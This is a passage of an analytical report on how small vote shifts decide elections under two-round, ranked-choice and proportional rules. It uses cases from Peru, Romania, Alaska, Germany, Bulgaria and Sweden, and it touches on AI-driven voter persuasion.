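If Honduras had used a two-round system in 2025, Asfura's lead of 27,026 votes over Nasralla would not have made him president. Neither man had a majority, and Moncada was about 20 points behind both, so Asfura and Nasralla would have met in a runoff whichever of them came first. Moncada's supporters would then have chosen between the two. A two-round system can make a narrow first-round lead irrelevant, but it also adds cutoffs that plurality elections don't have.

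### Three cutoffs

A two-round election has up to three cutoffs that can decide the winner: a majority in the first round, the line between second and third place in that round, and a majority in the runoff.

In Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Lula da Silva won 48.4% of the first-round vote, about 1.9 million votes short of a majority, and then beat Jair Bolsonaro in the runoff by 50.9% to 49.1%. A first-round majority avoids a runoff, so it helps most when the leader would probably lose one. For a candidate with a 75% chance of winning the runoff, it adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning the election. Some countries set a lower threshold for winning in the first round. Costa Rica requires 40%, and Argentina requires 45%, or 40% with a ten-point lead.

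The three cutoffs fit into one formula:

chance of winning = chance of a first-round majority + the sum, over all possible opponents, of (chance of meeting that opponent in a runoff × chance of beating them)

Suppose a leading candidate is certain to reach a runoff and equally likely to face A or B. She has a 70% chance of beating A and a 40% chance of beating B, so her overall chance of winning is 55%. If persuasion makes A 2 percentage points more likely to finish second, her overall chance rises by 2% × (70 − 40), or 0.6 points. If she had the same chance against both, her overall chance wouldn't change, but who finishes second would still matter to voters if A and B would govern differently.

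France's 2002 presidential election shows how much the choice of opponent can matter. In the first round, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front beat the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, to second place by 194,600 votes. Two weeks later, he lost the runoff to President Jacques Chirac by 82% to 18%. Polls had put Chirac and Jospin roughly level. If 97,301 of Le Pen's first-round voters, about 0.3% of all votes cast, had chosen Jospin instead, Chirac would have faced a competitive runoff and might have lost the presidency.

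The contest for second place may also tend to be closer than the contest for first. In the previous section's simple model with five candidates, the average gap is 0.50 standard deviations between second and third and 0.67 between first and second. With ten candidates, the gaps are 0.35 and 0.54. Honduras didn't fit this pattern, because the gap between second and third was far larger than the gap between first and second. But in a crowded field without a dominant pair, several candidates often have similar support just below the leader.

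### Peru in 2026

Peru had such a field, with 35 presidential tickets. Keiko Fujimori, who is right-wing, came first with only 17.2%. According to Andina, the left-wing Roberto Sánchez came second with 2,015,114 votes (12.031%), and Rafael López Aliaga, who is further to the right than Fujimori, had 1,993,904 (11.904%). If 10,606 of Sánchez's voters, about 0.06% of all valid votes, had chosen López Aliaga instead, the two would have swapped places.

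The runoff was also extremely close. Fujimori won it by 9,223,396 votes to 9,173,755, a lead of 49,641, so Sánchez would have won if 24,821 Fujimori voters had switched. That is 0.13% of the valid vote, about twice the share needed to change who advanced to the runoff.

Whether the April cutoff could also have changed the president depends on how Fujimori would have done against López Aliaga. Two polls covered both possible runoffs in late April, while second place was still in dispute. Ipsos' *Estudio de opinión* (2026), a survey of 1,208 people, had Fujimori and Sánchez tied at 38%, but López Aliaga ahead of Fujimori by 34% to 31%. IEP's *Informe de opinión de abril III 2026* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,207 people by the Institute of Peruvian Studies, had Sánchez ahead of Fujimori by 32% to 31% and López Aliaga ahead of her by 29% to 20%. IEP asked the two questions in random order, so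 the order can't explain the difference.

The next table converts these polls into chances of winning. It excludes respondents who chose neither candidate and is based on an assumed standard deviation of 11 points in the final margin, like that in Gelman and colleagues' early forecast for 1992. The last three rows show the effect if persuasion makes López Aliaga 2 percentage points more likely to take second place from Sánchez. Switching 0.1% of voters from Sánchez to López Aliaga would do that if forecasters expected a tie between them, with a standard deviation of 4 points in the gap.

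| | Using the Ipsos poll | Using the IEP poll |
|---|---|---|
| Fujimori's chance against Sánchez | 50% | 44% |
| Fujimori's chance against López Aliaga | 34% | 5% |
| Change in López Aliaga's chance of becoming president | +1.3 points | +1.9 points |
| Change in Sánchez's chance | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Change in Fujimori's chance | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Sánchez and López Aliaga have the most to gain or lose, because neither can win without finishing second. Fujimori is affected only by which of them she faces. Second place also matters a great deal to left-wing voters, because a runoff between Fujimori and López Aliaga would have had no left-wing candidate. In IEP's poll, 34% said they would cast a blank or invalid vote in that runoff, compared with 24% in one between Fujimori and Sánchez.

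These chances are rough estimates, because the polls disagree widely about López Aliaga and six weeks of campaigning could have changed his standing. But both polls had him ahead of Fujimori, so 10,606 voters in April could quite possibly have changed who became president, as 24,821 could have in June.

The polls also suggest that Fujimori could have lost by winning more first-round votes. If she had taken 21,211 votes from Sánchez, he would have dropped to third, and she would have faced López Aliaga, who was polling better against her. Taking votes from López Aliaga was safer. It kept him out of the runoff, and 61% of his supporters told IEP that they would vote for her against Sánchez anyway. A campaign can therefore hurt its own candidate by persuading the wrong rival's supporters.

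Planning for this cutoff would have been very hard. Ipsos' *Simulacro confidencial* (2026), a confidential poll from the day before the vote, put Ricardo Belmont second with 11.1% of valid votes, but he finished fifth. IEP's *Informe confidencial* (2026) shows Sánchez rising from 0.6% in January to 7.2% in early April, while López Aliaga fell from 14.7% to 9.3%. In IEP's *Informe de opinión de abril II 2026* (2026), more than 40% of voters said they had decided in the last week or on election day. The candidates who finished second to fifth were within 1.9 points of each other, so a few more votes could have helped any of them, but nobody knew beforehand which pair would be closest.

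Problems with the voting and biased news coverage may also have affected the results. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Peru 2026 Final Report* (2026) describes late deliveries of election material to 66 voting centres in Lima, 13 of which couldn't open until the next day. Confirming second place took five weeks, which left Sánchez three weeks to campaign as an official finalist. The mission's *Competitive run-off and polarising campaign culminate in technical tie* (2026) reports that during the runoff, more than half of private television's coverage of Sánchez and his party was negative, while 96% of Fujimori's was neutral or positive. Third parties also paid for online advertisements attacking Sánchez and didn't label them as political.

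The observers didn't estimate how many votes any of this changed. They found fake or coordinated accounts spreading claims of electoral fraud, which López Aliaga promoted without evidence. Andina's *Peru 2026 Elections* (2026) quotes the mission's finding of "no indications of intentional manipulation" at any stage of the process.

### Poland and Romania

In Poland's 2025 presidential election, only the runoff was close enough for small shifts in votes to change the outcome. Polskie Radio's *Conservative Karol Nawrocki elected Polish president* (2025) reports that Nawrocki beat Trzaskowski by 10,606,628 votes to 10,237,177, or 50.89% to 49.11%. Trzaskowski had led the first round by 31.4% to 29.5%, and the far-right candidate Sławomir Mentzen, who came third with about 15%, was too far behind for small shifts to change the finalists.

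Changing the winner would have required 184,726 runoff voters to switch, or 0.9% of the total, which is between six and seven times the share needed in Peru. Both finalists appeared on Mentzen's YouTube channel to appeal to his roughly 3 million voters, who, like many participants in Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, had to choose again. Ptak reports in Notes from Poland that, in an exit poll, 87% of the Mentzen supporters who voted in the runoff chose Nawrocki. If the figure had been about 80%, Trzaskowski would probably have won, so second preferences can decide an election even when the order of the first-round candidates doesn't.

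Romania's annulled election of November 2024 had an even smaller gap than Peru's. Elena Lasconi, a liberal reformist, finished second, 2,740 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. If 1,371 of her voters, about 0.015% of the total, had chosen Ciolacu, he would have reached the runoff instead. The far-right independent Călin Georgescu came first with 22.9%. Ukrinform's *Romania's Constitutional Court annuls first-round presidential election results over meddling* reports that the court ordered a recount before it annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the planned runoff.

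The allegations of illegal online influence concerned support for Georgescu, whose own place in the runoff was much more secure. For him to finish third, at least 232,848 of his voters, or 2.5% of those who voted, would have had to switch to Lasconi and Ciolacu in the right proportions, or 350,642 would have had to stay home. An influence campaign that moved a tenth of a point could have determined his opponent, but putting him in the runoff would have required moving several points.

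Investigators have published much more about what the accounts did than about how they affected voters. Declassified intelligence documents reported by VSquare describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became more active two weeks before the vote, including 797 that dated from 2016 and had been mostly inactive. Spotmedia reports that the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, later described more than 20,000 bots that were created in 2022 and 2023, used email addresses registered in Russia, and were activated a day before the vote. These descriptions differ on timing, though a fuller official explanation might reconcile them. Florența attributes the online campaign to Russia in Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025).

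TikTok blocked or removed at least 63.8 million fake likes and 31.1 million fake follow requests in Romania between September and December 2024, according to its own figures, which VSquare also reported. Likes are cheap, though. VSquare describes a purchase of a thousand for under three euros. Likes may help a video reach more people, but they don't show how many real voters watched it or changed their minds.

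The Constitutional Court did not need an estimate of votes changed to annul the presidential election. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, summarises the court's reasons: supporters had promoted one candidate online without labelling the material as election advertising, the campaign had misused platform algorithms and AI, and the candidate had declared no campaign spending. In November 2026, Elbers (2026) reported, in a piece titled *2024*, that President Nicușor Dan had said the annulment did not rest legally on Russian interference, but that Russia had tried to manipulate the election. Two years after the annulment, there was still no official report, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026).

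An effect of several points would be far larger than the effects of advertising in American general elections. But Georgescu was much less familiar to voters than an American presidential nominee, and Broockman and Kalla found that messages about less familiar candidates have more effect. A large effect is possible, but so is a small one combined with widespread anger at the governing parties. The evidence published so far can't distinguish between these explanations. It does support the narrower claims that somebody ran a large covert operation for Georgescu, and that the race for second place was close enough that even a very weak message could have changed who faced him in the runoff.

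### Candidates whom most voters reject

The main argument for a runoff is that it stops a candidate from winning only because the majority split its vote. In the previous section's example, Right won under plurality with 48 of 100 votes because Red and Green split the other 52. In a runoff, Right loses 52 to 48 whichever opponent it faces, and needs three voters to switch before it can win. Red and Green have the same chance against Right, so the close contest between them for second place doesn't affect Right's prospects.

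This protection is weaker if a candidate can win outright in the first round without a majority. In *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* (2013), Laurent Bouton analysed three-candidate elections in which voters consider who is likely to win. He found that when the first-round threshold is below 50%, a candidate who would lose to either rival head to head may systematically win. Bouton called this the Ortega effect, after Daniel Ortega, who won Nicaragua's presidency in 2006 with 38% of the vote. Nicaragua's rules let a candidate win with 35% and a five-point lead.

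Bouton also found that even under a two-round system, voters may abandon all but two candidates in the first round. Voters' beliefs about who has a chance can therefore still decide the result, so false information about candidates' standing could do harm under this rule too.

Runoffs may also lower the stakes of an election. Massimo Bordignon, Tommaso Nannicini and Guido Tabellini compared Italian towns in *Moderating Political Extremism* (2016). Towns with more than 15,000 inhabitants elect their mayors in two rounds and smaller ones in a single round, and towns just above and just below that line should otherwise be similar. The towns with runoffs had more candidates but less volatile tax policy. They argue that in a single round, moderate parties need to ally with more extreme ones to avoid splitting the vote, while in a runoff system the moderates can run separately, so the extremes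 have less bargaining power.

If that holds more widely, a small effect that changes the winner of a runoff should change policy less than one that changes the winner under plurality. But the finding is about tax policy in Italian towns and may not apply to a national presidency. The larger number of candidates under runoffs can also make small effects matter more, because it divides the first-round vote and may bring second and third place closer together.

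Peru shows how limited the protection can be. The two finalists together won only 29.2% of valid first-round votes, according to Congreso del Perú. In Ipsos' April survey, 48% of people said they would definitely not vote for Fujimori, and 43% said the same of Sánchez. The runoff guaranteed that the winner would beat one opponent, but not that most Peruvians would find the winner acceptable or that none of the 33 eliminated candidates would have beaten both finalists.

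### The order of elimination

Ranked ballots avoid the need for a second election day, but under the alternative vote every elimination is a possible cutoff.

Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022 had three main candidates. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first preferences, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,973 and 53,810. After election officials eliminated Begich, 27,053 of his ballots went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, and Peltola won by 91,266 to 86,026.

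Begich would have won if he had survived that round. About 34,000 of Palin's voters ranked him second and about 3,700 ranked Peltola second, so he would have beaten Peltola by roughly 8,400 votes. He was 5,163 votes behind Palin when officials eliminated him, so they would have eliminated her instead if 2,582 of her voters had ranked him first.

With only three candidates, it is possible to check every order of elimination that produces a different winner:

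| Eliminated first | Final pair | Winner | Fewest ballots that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | Peltola and Palin | Palin | 2,621 |
| Palin | Peltola and Begich | Begich | 2,582 |
| Peltola | Palin and Begich | Either | At least 12,939 |

The margin of victory was therefore 2,582 ballots, about 1.4% of the total. In this election, that was almost the same as the number needed to overturn the final-round lead, but the two can differ widely, as in the Balmain election described earlier.

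Checking every order quickly becomes impractical, because ten candidates can be eliminated in more than 3.6 million orders. In *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections* (2011), Thomas Magrino, Ronald Rivest and colleagues developed a method that usually avoids most of this work. It starts with the last candidates standing and adds earlier eliminations one at a time, working backwards. For each partial order, it calculates a minimum number of ballots that would have to change. If this minimum is higher than the best complete answer found so far, the method discards every order with that ending. In Alaska, for example, once the search has found the answer of 2,582, it can ignore all the orders in which Peltola goes out first. Blom and colleagues later made the search faster by calculating higher minimums, which rule out more orders earlier.

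Alaska's ballots also confirm an oddity that polls only suggested in Peru. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune, 2022) shows that Peltola could have lost by gaining votes. If 5,164 people who ranked only Palin had put Peltola first instead, Palin would have dropped below Begich and been eliminated. Most of Palin's transferred votes would then have gone to Begich, and he would have beaten Peltola by about 3,200 votes. Social choice theorists call this a monotonicity failure. Showing it in Alaska doesn't require guessing how people would vote in a second round, because they had already ranked the candidates on their ballots.

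A campaign in Alaska could have changed the winner without changing anybody's first choice. Of Begich's voters, 11,290 ranked neither Palin nor Peltola, so their ballots dropped out when he was eliminated. If 5,241 of them had ranked Palin second, she would have won. It might be easier to persuade somebody to add a second choice than to abandon a favourite, especially when both candidates belong to the same party. In the AI voting experiments described earlier, people named only one choice, so the results don't show how many people AI could persuade to add a second.

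## Proportional systems and electoral thresholds

Under proportional representation, a small shift in votes usually moves one seat or none. In a chamber of 150 seats elected as a single district, such as the Dutch House of Representatives, 0.1% of the vote corresponds to 0.15 of a seat, so a party that gains that much has about a 15% chance of winning another seat. Under the cube law, the same gain would give a leading party in a close plurality election about three times as many additional seats on average.

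Small shifts in votes can have much larger effects at three cutoffs: an electoral threshold, the number of seats a coalition needs for a majority, and first place. First place matters because the largest party usually leads the coalition talks.

### The last seat

Suppose 100,000 people elect a council of nine under the Sainte-Laguë formula. The results that win seats are in bold.

| Party | Votes ÷ 1 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 5 | ÷ 7 | Seats |
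|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **41,000** | **13,667** | **8,200** | **5,857** | 4 |
| B | **29,000** | **9,667** | 5,800 | 4,143 | 2 |
| C | **20,000** | **6,667** | 4,000 | 2,857 | 2 |
| D | **10,000** | 3,333 | 2,000 | 1,429 | 1 |

A wins the last seat with 5,857, just ahead of B's 5,800. If 167 voters switch from A to B, B takes that seat. A coalition of A and D would then also lose its majority, falling from five of the nine seats to four, although it would still have 50.8% of the vote.

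In a large parliament, one seat rarely matters this much. German officials get the same results as Sainte-Laguë by a different method. As the Federal Returning Officer's *Mustersitzberechnung Wahlrecht 25. Änderungsgesetz BWG* explains, they look for a number of votes per seat that produces exactly the right number of seats after rounding. If their first attempt produces too many seats, they raise the number of votes per seat. In 2025 the last of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, the German parliament, went to the CSU, the Bavarian sister party of the CDU. The CDU would have taken it with about 12,400 more votes, but the two parties sit together as the CDU/CSU, so this would not have changed who governed.

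When a country elects its parliament in regional districts, each district has its own last seat to fill, so a national shift in votes is more likely to move at least one seat than it would be in a single nationwide district. The average change in a party's total is about as small under both systems.

### Germany in 2025

A party normally needs 5% of the valid second votes, the votes for party lists, to share in the Bundestag's seats. Parties that lead in at least three constituencies are exempt, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Vorläufige Sitzberechnung und Verteilung der Mandate*. The Left Party used this exemption in 2021, when it won 39 seats with 4.9% of the vote. Parties of national minorities are also exempt, so the SSW, which represents Danes and Frisians in the north, won a seat in 2025 with 0.2%.

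BSW, a left-wing populist party founded in 2024, had no such exemption. It won 2,472,947 votes, or 4.981%, and missed the 5% threshold by 9,529 votes, fewer than one voter in 5,000. No party had ever missed the Bundestag so narrowly, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Keine Neuauszählung der Bundestagswahl* (2026).

The next table shows how many seats each party won and how many it would have won if BSW had reached exactly 5%. The figures in the second column come from applying the Sainte-Laguë formula to the vote totals in the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Endgültige Ergebnisse in den Urnen- und Briefwahlbezirken der Bundestagswahl 2025 nach Ländern* (2025), on the assumption that BSW's extra votes came from parties that won no seats.

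| Party | Seats won | Seats with BSW on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 208 | 197 |
| AfD | 152 | 144 |
| SPD | 120 | 113 |
| Greens | 85 | 80 |
| Left Party | 64 | 61 |
| BSW | 0 | 34 |
| SSW | 1 | 1 |
| CDU/CSU and SPD together | 328 | 310 |

A majority takes 316 seats. The CDU/CSU and SPD, which formed the government, hold 328, but with BSW in parliament they would have been six short of a majority. About 750 further votes would have given BSW a 35th seat, and 35 is the number of seats the party itself claims.

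The two governing parties won 44.9% of the vote but have 52% of the seats, because 13.7% of voters chose parties that won no seats. With BSW still out of parliament, roughly 850,000 voters would have had to switch from the governing parties to others in parliament to remove the majority, about 90 times as many as BSW needed to get in.

BSW could have won the 9,529 votes it lacked from supporters of any other party. It would have needed 10,031 votes from people who hadn't voted, because each extra valid vote raises the number that makes up 5%. BSW would also have entered parliament if 190,572 supporters of other parties had stayed at home, because fewer valid votes lower that number.

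If the chatbot campaign on Meta described earlier had reached every German voter, it would have gained BSW an estimated 22,000 votes, more than twice as many as the party needed to reach the threshold. But if the conversations had been only 14% as persuasive as in the survey, the figure experts guessed for video, BSW would have gained about 3,000 votes and still missed the threshold.

None of the AI experiments described earlier promoted a small party. A new party may be easier to promote than a familiar one, since Broockman and Kalla found that messages about less familiar candidates had more effect. Its support may also be less stable. According to DW's *Sahra Wagenknecht* (2025), BSW was polling at around 10% in September 2024 and won half that five months later. Anyone planning a campaign that autumn would have had little reason to think a few thousand votes could matter.

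DW also noted that with BSW in parliament, the CDU's leader, Friedrich Merz, would probably have needed a three-way coalition. He could still have become chancellor, but a third party would have had a say in his government.

### The demand for a recount

BSW asked for a recount, but not a new election. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zweite Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2025) summarises its objection that officials had credited some of its votes to Bündnis Deutschland, a tiny party with a similar name listed next to it on most ballot papers. About one lost vote in every ten polling districts would have accounted for the shortfall. Corrections after the preliminary count had already given BSW 4,277 more votes, while total valid votes rose by only 7,425.

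The Bundestag's election review committee recommended rejecting the request for a recount. The CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and Left Party voted for that recommendation and the AfD voted against it. All five would have lost seats if BSW had entered parliament, though the AfD, as the largest opposition party, might have gained from the government losing its majority. The full Bundestag rejected the request on 18 December 2025.

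BSW then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed the complaint as inadmissible on 20 October 2026 and published the decision on 18 November, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. BSW had projected from its own checks that officials might have miscounted about 33,000 of its votes, but the judges wanted concrete facts showing an error that affected the distribution of seats. *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt* (Rath, 2026) reports that the decision was unanimous and rules out a recount.

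BSW also argued that at least 213,000 Germans abroad could not vote because their postal ballots arrived late or not at all. Even if all of them had voted, BSW would have needed about 9.5% of their votes to reach the threshold, nearly twice its share of the counted votes. The party thought 15% was realistic. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sechste Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2026), the committee recommended rejecting this objection too.

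### Bulgaria in 2024

In Bulgaria, a similar challenge succeeded. Parties there need 4% of the vote to enter the 240-seat parliament. In the official count of the October 2024 election, the nationalist party Velichie had 3.999%, which left it 21 votes short. The Constitutional Court had experts re-examine ballots from many polling stations, and in March 2025 it ruled that the result was partly wrong. The corrected count put Velichie over the threshold and gave it 10 seats.

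By then Bulgaria had a government, formed in January by the centre-right GERB, the Socialists and the populist party There Is Such a People, with outside support from a fourth group. The correction cut the seats of these four from 126 to 121, the smallest possible majority. The government survived, but a single defection could now make it lose a vote in parliament.

So the correction didn't change who governed, even though Velichie had missed the threshold by a far smaller margin than BSW. The closer a party is to a threshold, the more easily it could gain or lose its seats, but whether that would change the government also depends on how many seats the coalition has to spare.

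### Coalition majorities and lent votes

Sweden's parliament has 349 seats, so a majority is 175. In September 2026 the four opposition parties, led by the Social Democrats, won 176 seats. The governing parties and their ally, the far-right Sweden Democrats, won 173, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Den nya riksdagen efter valet* (2026). In 2022 the right had won by the same 176 to 173.

Apelblat (2026), in *Elections in Sweden undecided after loss for far-right party*, reported that Sweden's left bloc led the right by 0.45 percentage points, or 28,600 votes, with 95% of polling stations counted. About 14,300 people switching from the left bloc to the right, 0.2% of the 6.8 million who voted, would have closed that gap, and a few more would probably have kept the right in power. McElroy (2026), in *Sweden's left bloc wins power after divisive election*, reported that the Social Democrats'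 leader, Magdalena Andersson, would return as prime minister.

A bloc with a majority still has to agree on a government. The Centre Party and the Left Party are both among the four parties that together have 176 seats. Before the election, the Centre Party had refused to join a coalition with the Left Party, while the Left Party was demanding ministers, according to *Wahlmonitor* (2026) by the Institut für Europäische Politik in Berlin. If the Centre Party had been willing to work with either side, a narrow lead for one bloc would have mattered less.

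Sweden's threshold is 4%, and most forecasts put the Liberals, the smallest party on the right, below it, but they won 5.4%. In an exit poll, about 42% of their voters said they had voted for the Moderates, the largest governing party, in 2022, and only 30% said they had voted Liberal. IEP concludes that many people voted Liberal tactically, to keep the existing alliance together.

Supporters of a large party have a good reason to lend votes to a small ally in danger of missing the threshold. If the ally is 0.1 points short in Sweden and 0.1% of voters move to it, the large party loses about a third of a seat and the ally gains about 14. If the Liberals had won only 3.9% and the rest of their voters had chosen the Moderates, the right would have had about 167 seats instead of 173. The right still lost, so these votes did not change who governed. Some former Moderate voters may have come to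 prefer the Liberals, and an exit poll about past votes can't rule that out.

As with strategic voting under plurality, a false poll can change the result. Suppose that the threshold is 4%, and a small party has 3.2% of the vote from loyal supporters and another 1% from supporters of other parties who are voting for it to keep it above the threshold. If a false poll shows it safely on 5% and a quarter of those borrowed voters go back to their usual parties, it falls to 3.95% and loses all its seats. A chatbot that recommends parties could cause the same problem by using an old poll.

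### First place

The largest party usually gets the first chance to form a government. In Sweden, the speaker of parliament normally asks that party's leader to begin talks, and turns to the next party if the talks fail. In 2026, the Social Democrats led the Moderates by too much for a small shift in votes to change their order.

In the Dutch election of October 2025, the liberal party D66 and Geert Wilders's far-right PVV each won 26 of the 150 seats, with D66 ahead by about 30,000 votes. If about 15,000 D66 voters had switched to the PVV, it would have come first. D66's leader, Rob Jetten, later became prime minister. But the other large parties had said before the election that they wouldn't govern with Wilders, so he probably couldn't have formed a majority even if the PVV had come first.

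First place matters still less when one side already has a majority. In Germany's 2002 election, the SPD won 18,488,668 votes and the CDU/CSU 18,482,641, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wahlergebnisse auf Bundesebene* (2025). A switch of only 3,014 voters from the SPD to the CDU/CSU would have reversed the order. But the SPD and the Greens together had 306 seats, and the CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP had 295, so the SPD could have stayed in government from second place.

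Some countries add a plurality contest to a proportional election by giving bonus seats to the party that finishes first. In Greece's election of May 2012, the largest party received 50 bonus seats out of 300. New Democracy won 108 seats with 18.9% of the vote, while Syriza won 52 with 16.8%.

### The height of the threshold

A party that just crosses a threshold wins roughly the threshold multiplied by the number of seats in the chamber. In a 150-seat chamber, that is about 6 seats with a 4% threshold and about 15 with a 10% threshold. The Netherlands requires only enough votes for one full seat, or 0.67%, so a party that just misses the threshold loses one seat.

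A high threshold can also leave far more voters without representation. Turkey's was 10% until 2022. In the 2002 election, almost half of voters chose parties that fell below it, and the AKP won about two-thirds of the seats with 34% of the vote. The True Path Party won 9.5% of the vote and no seats. But voters may abandon small parties when the threshold is high, as they abandon trailing candidates under plurality. A higher threshold could therefore leave fewer parties close to it, though each would have more seats to lose.

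Districts with few seats create a similar barrier even without a legal threshold. In a five-seat district, a party normally needs about an eighth of the vote to win a seat. But a party that falls short there loses only one seat and may still win others elsewhere.

The chance that a small shift gets a party into parliament depends on how close to the threshold the party is expected to finish and how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose forecasters expect a party to finish exactly on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Persuading 0.1% of voters to switch to it then raises its chance of getting in by about 4 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the increase is about 2 percentage points. If the party is instead expected to finish 2 points above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the increase is only about 0.5 percentage points. In the evenly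 matched plurality race described earlier, where the standard deviation of the margin was 6 points, the same switch added 1.3 percentage points to a candidate's chance of winning.

These figures are for entering parliament. The chance of changing the government is lower, because a party's entry often does not change which side has a majority. A forecast standard deviation of 1 point may also be too small, given how far the Swedish Liberals finished above their predicted share.

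### Several parties near the line

A close result becomes more likely when there are more small parties. If one party is expected to finish on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1 point, it has an 8% chance of finishing within 0.1 points of it. With three such parties, the chance that at least one finishes that close is about 22%, if their results are independent. But a campaign for one party gains nothing if only a different party finishes close.

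The effect of helping one party over the threshold can also depend on whether another party clears it. In Germany's 2013 election, the FDP won 4.8% and the AfD 4.7%, so both missed the 5% threshold. The CDU/CSU won 311 of 631 seats and governed with the SPD. If the FDP alone had reached 5%, it and the CDU/CSU would have had about 52% of the seats and could have continued their existing coalition. If the AfD had also reached 5%, the CDU/CSU and FDP would have had about 49%.

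The FDP needed about 103,000 more votes, or 0.24% of the total. CDU/CSU supporters could have supplied them by lending their votes, which would have lost the CDU/CSU one or two seats. The CDU had discouraged this during the campaign, after many of its supporters lent the FDP their votes in a state election earlier that year and the CDU lost seats to the FDP.

### Do proportional rules limit small effects?

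Proportional systems reduce the importance of small persuasion effects for most parties in most elections. A party that expects 20% of the vote is in no danger of missing the threshold, and another 0.1% usually brings it nothing. Coalition government also limits the effect of a change in seats. If BSW had entered the German parliament in 2025, Friedrich Merz would probably have needed another coalition partner. If the FDP had entered in 2013, Angela Merkel's coalition partner could have changed, but she would probably have remained chancellor. In a close plurality election for president, by contrast, a small shift in votes can change who wins.

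That protection is weaker where parties form two fixed blocs. In Israel's 2022 election, Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc and its opponents won almost the same number of votes, but his bloc won 64 of the 120 seats. Two parties opposed to him, Meretz and Balad, missed the 3.25% threshold, Meretz by about 4,000 votes. Netanyahu's bloc would probably have lost its majority if both had cleared the threshold, but probably not if only Meretz had.

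Narrow misses at the threshold are more common than BSW's record might suggest. In three of Germany's four federal elections from 2013 to 2025, at least one party finished less than half a point below 5%: the FDP and AfD in 2013, the Left Party in 2021 and BSW in 2025. The Left Party still received proportional seats under the exception for constituency winners. Four elections in one country are a small sample, and the Bulgarian and Israeli cases are well known because they were close, so these examples don't give a reliable rate of narrow misses for proportional systems in general.

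Lowering the threshold would reduce the number of seats that depend on a few votes for a small party. It would help less in a country divided into two nearly equal blocs. All eight parties in Sweden's parliament finished well above the 4% threshold in 2026, but the choice of government still depended on about 0.2% of voters.

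## Comparing the rules on one scale

The gap between first and second place shows how close a one-seat contest was, but it means little in a district that elects nine members. To compare voting rules, some political scientists count the votes needed to change who wins a seat in a district. Others estimate the chance that the largest party in parliament will lose its lead.

### Votes needed to move a seat

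André Blais and Ignacio Lago proposed a measure in 2009 that can be calculated from just the votes, the number of seats and the rule for allocating seats. It is the smallest number of extra votes that would give any party another seat, with the other parties' votes unchanged, divided by the number of votes cast per seat. In the nine-seat council described earlier, B needed 286 more votes to take the last seat from A, which is 2.6% of the votes cast per seat and 0.29% of all votes.

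The choice between these two percentages affects whether proportional elections look closer than plurality elections. Political scientists had long assumed that proportional elections were closer, and that their closeness varied less from district to district. *Measuring the Competitiveness of Elections* (Cox, Fiva and Smith, 2018) reports that Blais and Lago measured votes per seat and found neither claim to be true. Cox, Fiva and Smith measured shares of the total vote and found support for both. They used Swiss elections from 1971 to 2003 and Norwegian elections from 1909 to 1927, a period in which Norway replaced one-seat districts with larger ones. As the number of seats per district rose, the distance to the next seat shrank on average and varied less.

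Cox and colleagues argue that the right unit depends on how parties win votes. They write a party's incentive to campaign as a product:

benefit of extra effort = votes gained by the effort × seats gained by those votes × value of the seats

Their example has 1,000 voters for every seat and a party that starts with no votes. An advertisement wins 10% of the district's voters, however many there are, while a personal contact wins one voter half the time. The table shows what the party needs for its first seat under the D'Hondt formula.

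| Seats in the district | Share of the vote | Votes | Advertisements | Personal contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 20% | 800 | 2 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 10% | 900 | 1 | 1,800 |

A seat in a large district is easier to win with advertising, and harder to win with personal contact, than a seat in a small one. If every seat represents the same number of voters, Blais and Lago's measure ranks districts in the same order as a raw vote count. It therefore suits campaigns that pay for each contact, such as one that recruits people one at a time to talk to a chatbot. Altering an assistant that a tenth of voters already use is more like advertising, because it reaches a similar share of voters in a district of any size.

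Cox and colleagues prefer shares of the vote, partly because surveys in both countries found less personal contact in larger districts. They also looked at turnout, which should be higher where parties think a contest is close. In Norway's one-seat districts, turnout was 5.6 points lower where the gap was 10 points wider. In the larger districts, none of the measures was clearly related to turnout. Cox and colleagues argue that if closeness had varied as much as Blais and Lago's measure implies, parties would have noticed and worked harder in the close districts. Blais and Lago's explanation is that voters in large districts can't easily tell when a few votes would matter.

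The turnout test provides little evidence about persuasion, which can change votes without raising turnout. Both measures are also limited to individual districts and count every seat equally, though Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the seat that completes a majority may be worth more than the others.

### The chance of losing first place

Kayser and Lindstädt (2015), in *A Cross-National Measure of Electoral Competitiveness*, estimated the chance that the largest party in parliament would lose that position at the next election. They took the changes in the two largest parties' votes over the previous six elections, converted them into seats, and smoothed them into a probability curve. They then calculated how much of the curve lay beyond the largest party's current lead in seats.

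The comparison includes past changes in votes because a lead that is safe in one country may not be safe in another. Dutch votes changed little between elections in the period studied, while Canadian votes changed a lot, so the same lead was much less safe for a Canadian party.

Their data cover 22 rich democracies between 1960 and 2011. The average chance of losing first place ranged from 5% in Sweden to 50% in Australia. The country figures average 37% for the six countries with single-member districts and 21% for the 16 they class as proportional. But the groups overlap. Spain (43%) and Belgium (40%) had higher figures than Canada (36%) and Britain (34%).

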